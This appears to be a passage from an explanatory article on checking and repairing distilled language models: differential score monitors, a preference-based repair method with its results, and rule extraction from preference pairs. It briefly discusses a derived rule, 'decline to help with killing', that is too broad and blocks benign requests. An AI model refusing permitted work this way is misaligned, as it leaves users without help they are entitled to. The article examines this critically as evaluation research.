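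One such score, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. With two possible outcomes, a model that gives 90% to the one that occurs scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a model that gives it 60% scores 0.32. The monitor keeps a running average of the difference between the two models' scores, with a confidence interval around it. The interval's guarantee covers the whole run, so a user can check after every observation and stop when the interval excludes zero. Checking an ordinary 95% interval that often would raise false alarms more than 5% of the time. In tests on Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one, the monitor often identified the better model after a few hundred observations.

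Nobody has shown that this works for a language model's safety. The main obstacle is that no later event reveals whether a refusal was right, so people would have to label a sample of requests. The comparison may also need more data than a developer expects. In the table, the student's error rate is one percentage point higher than the reference's. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, so even 1,000 labeled prompts aren't enough to establish that the student is worse.

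Shared faults also cancel out in the difference. If both models began to fail on another 50 prompts, the student's error rate would double but the difference would stay at one point. A developer who uses a differential monitor therefore also has to track the student's own error rate.

### Repairing a distilled model

Once an assessment has found a fault, the developer could distill the student again with better data. But people who use a released model often don't have the data or the exact method that produced it. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, published a repair method for this case in November. It needs pairs of good and bad answers, plus ordinary text to stand in for the missing training data. The objective to minimize is

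change in predictions on the stand-in text + β × preference loss + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ is the distilled student's parameters and θ the repaired student's. The first and last terms keep the repaired model close to the original. The preference loss is

−log P(good) − α × log σ(log odds(good) − log odds(bad)).

P is a typical probability per token, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The odds are P/(1 − P), and σ is the function from the DPO loss. In one pair, the good answer traces fortune cookies to San Francisco and the bad one traces them to China.

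Solving this exactly would be expensive, so the researchers take a single approximate step:

θ = θ₀ − β × (G + λI)⁻¹ × gradient of the preference loss

The matrix G measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects predictions on the stand-in text, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by the inverse favors changes that improve the preferred behavior but barely affect those predictions.

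The researchers tested three GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million parameters and three Qwen students with 200 million to 1.2 billion. They measured the decline in performance by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. The ranges cover all three sizes and two choices of stand-in text.

| Students | Behavior repaired | Improvement in log odds | Change in perplexity |
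|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ethics | 5.3% to 8.6% | 0.4% to 1.6% worse |
| GPT-2 | Truthfulness | 1.6% to 4.8% | 0.6% worse to 0.7% better |
| Qwen | Ethics | 5.3% to 8.5% | 0.4% worse to almost unchanged |
| Qwen | Truthfulness | 4.0% to 6.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% better |

According to the abstract, perplexity rose by less than 1%, but it rose by more than that in three of the six GPT-2 ethics repairs. An 8% improvement in log odds doesn't mean 8% more good answers, and the researchers didn't test the models' free-form answers. They also report no results for the teachers or for any competing repair method, so we can't tell whether the students had inherited these faults or whether ordinary preference training would have worked as well.

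Like the anchoring penalty, the terms that protect the student's abilities also protect any faults that the answer pairs don't address. The method is therefore better suited to fixing a fault that someone has already identified than to repairing what a student learned from a reference whose faults are mostly unknown. Repair can also be incomplete. In *Imprinting*, preference training after distillation narrowed the difference between students of opposed teachers but didn't remove it.

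### Turning behavior into rules that people can correct

A developer can try to find faults nobody has thought to test for by describing the reference's behavior as a list of rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of answers and a record of which one someone preferred. A language model proposes rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output." The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the recorded choices, and retains those that predict best.

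Deriving rules from preference pairs can recover preferences that the model interpreting them doesn't share, which matters if the aim is to find faults. The researchers reversed a set of human preferences, so that the worse answer counted as preferred, and derived rules from 65 of the reversed pairs. On new pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the rules and 27% without them.

A developer could apply the method to a reference model by having it choose between answers. Suppose one resulting rule is "prefer the answer that declines to help with killing." A reader who remembers the Python example would see that the rule is too broad and limit it to people and animals.

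The corrected rules can then guide new training data, as in Specalign. To get answers that violated the rules, Wang and colleagues had one model write requests designed to make another break them. Each set of 8 to 13 rules produced between 277 and 720 pairs, so one mistaken rule could affect many examples. People should therefore correct the rules before the data is generated.

Findeis and colleagues call the conversion lossy and note that different lists of rules can fit the same choices. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found that a model using the recovered rules reproduced only about 65% of new human choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A reference model might be more consistent than a group of people, and so easier to describe, but the 2026 study didn't test this.

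Part of the loss occurs because a list doesn't determine what to do when rules conflict. Clifford and colleagues found that, with the rules held fixed, a model applying the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote among the rules only 73% of the time. Specalign avoids some of this ambiguity by ranking its rules, such as by putting prohibitions above encouragements. But the researchers chose that order, and a reference model may settle conflicts differently.

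Models also interpret the same rule differently, as the judges with a shared rubric did. When two different models both considered a rule relevant, they agreed on which answer it favored about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of the same model. Clifford and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find rules that people should revise. Rewriting the rules using examples where they had failed raised agreement between the model and the majority vote to 78%, but agreement with the human choices rose by only about one percentage point.

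Rare behavior is the most likely to be missed. By default, Findeis and colleagues discard any rule that applies to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, because such rules tend not to generalize. This would exclude a reference model's warning about one dangerous combination of medicines, though running the method on medical prompts alone might recover it.
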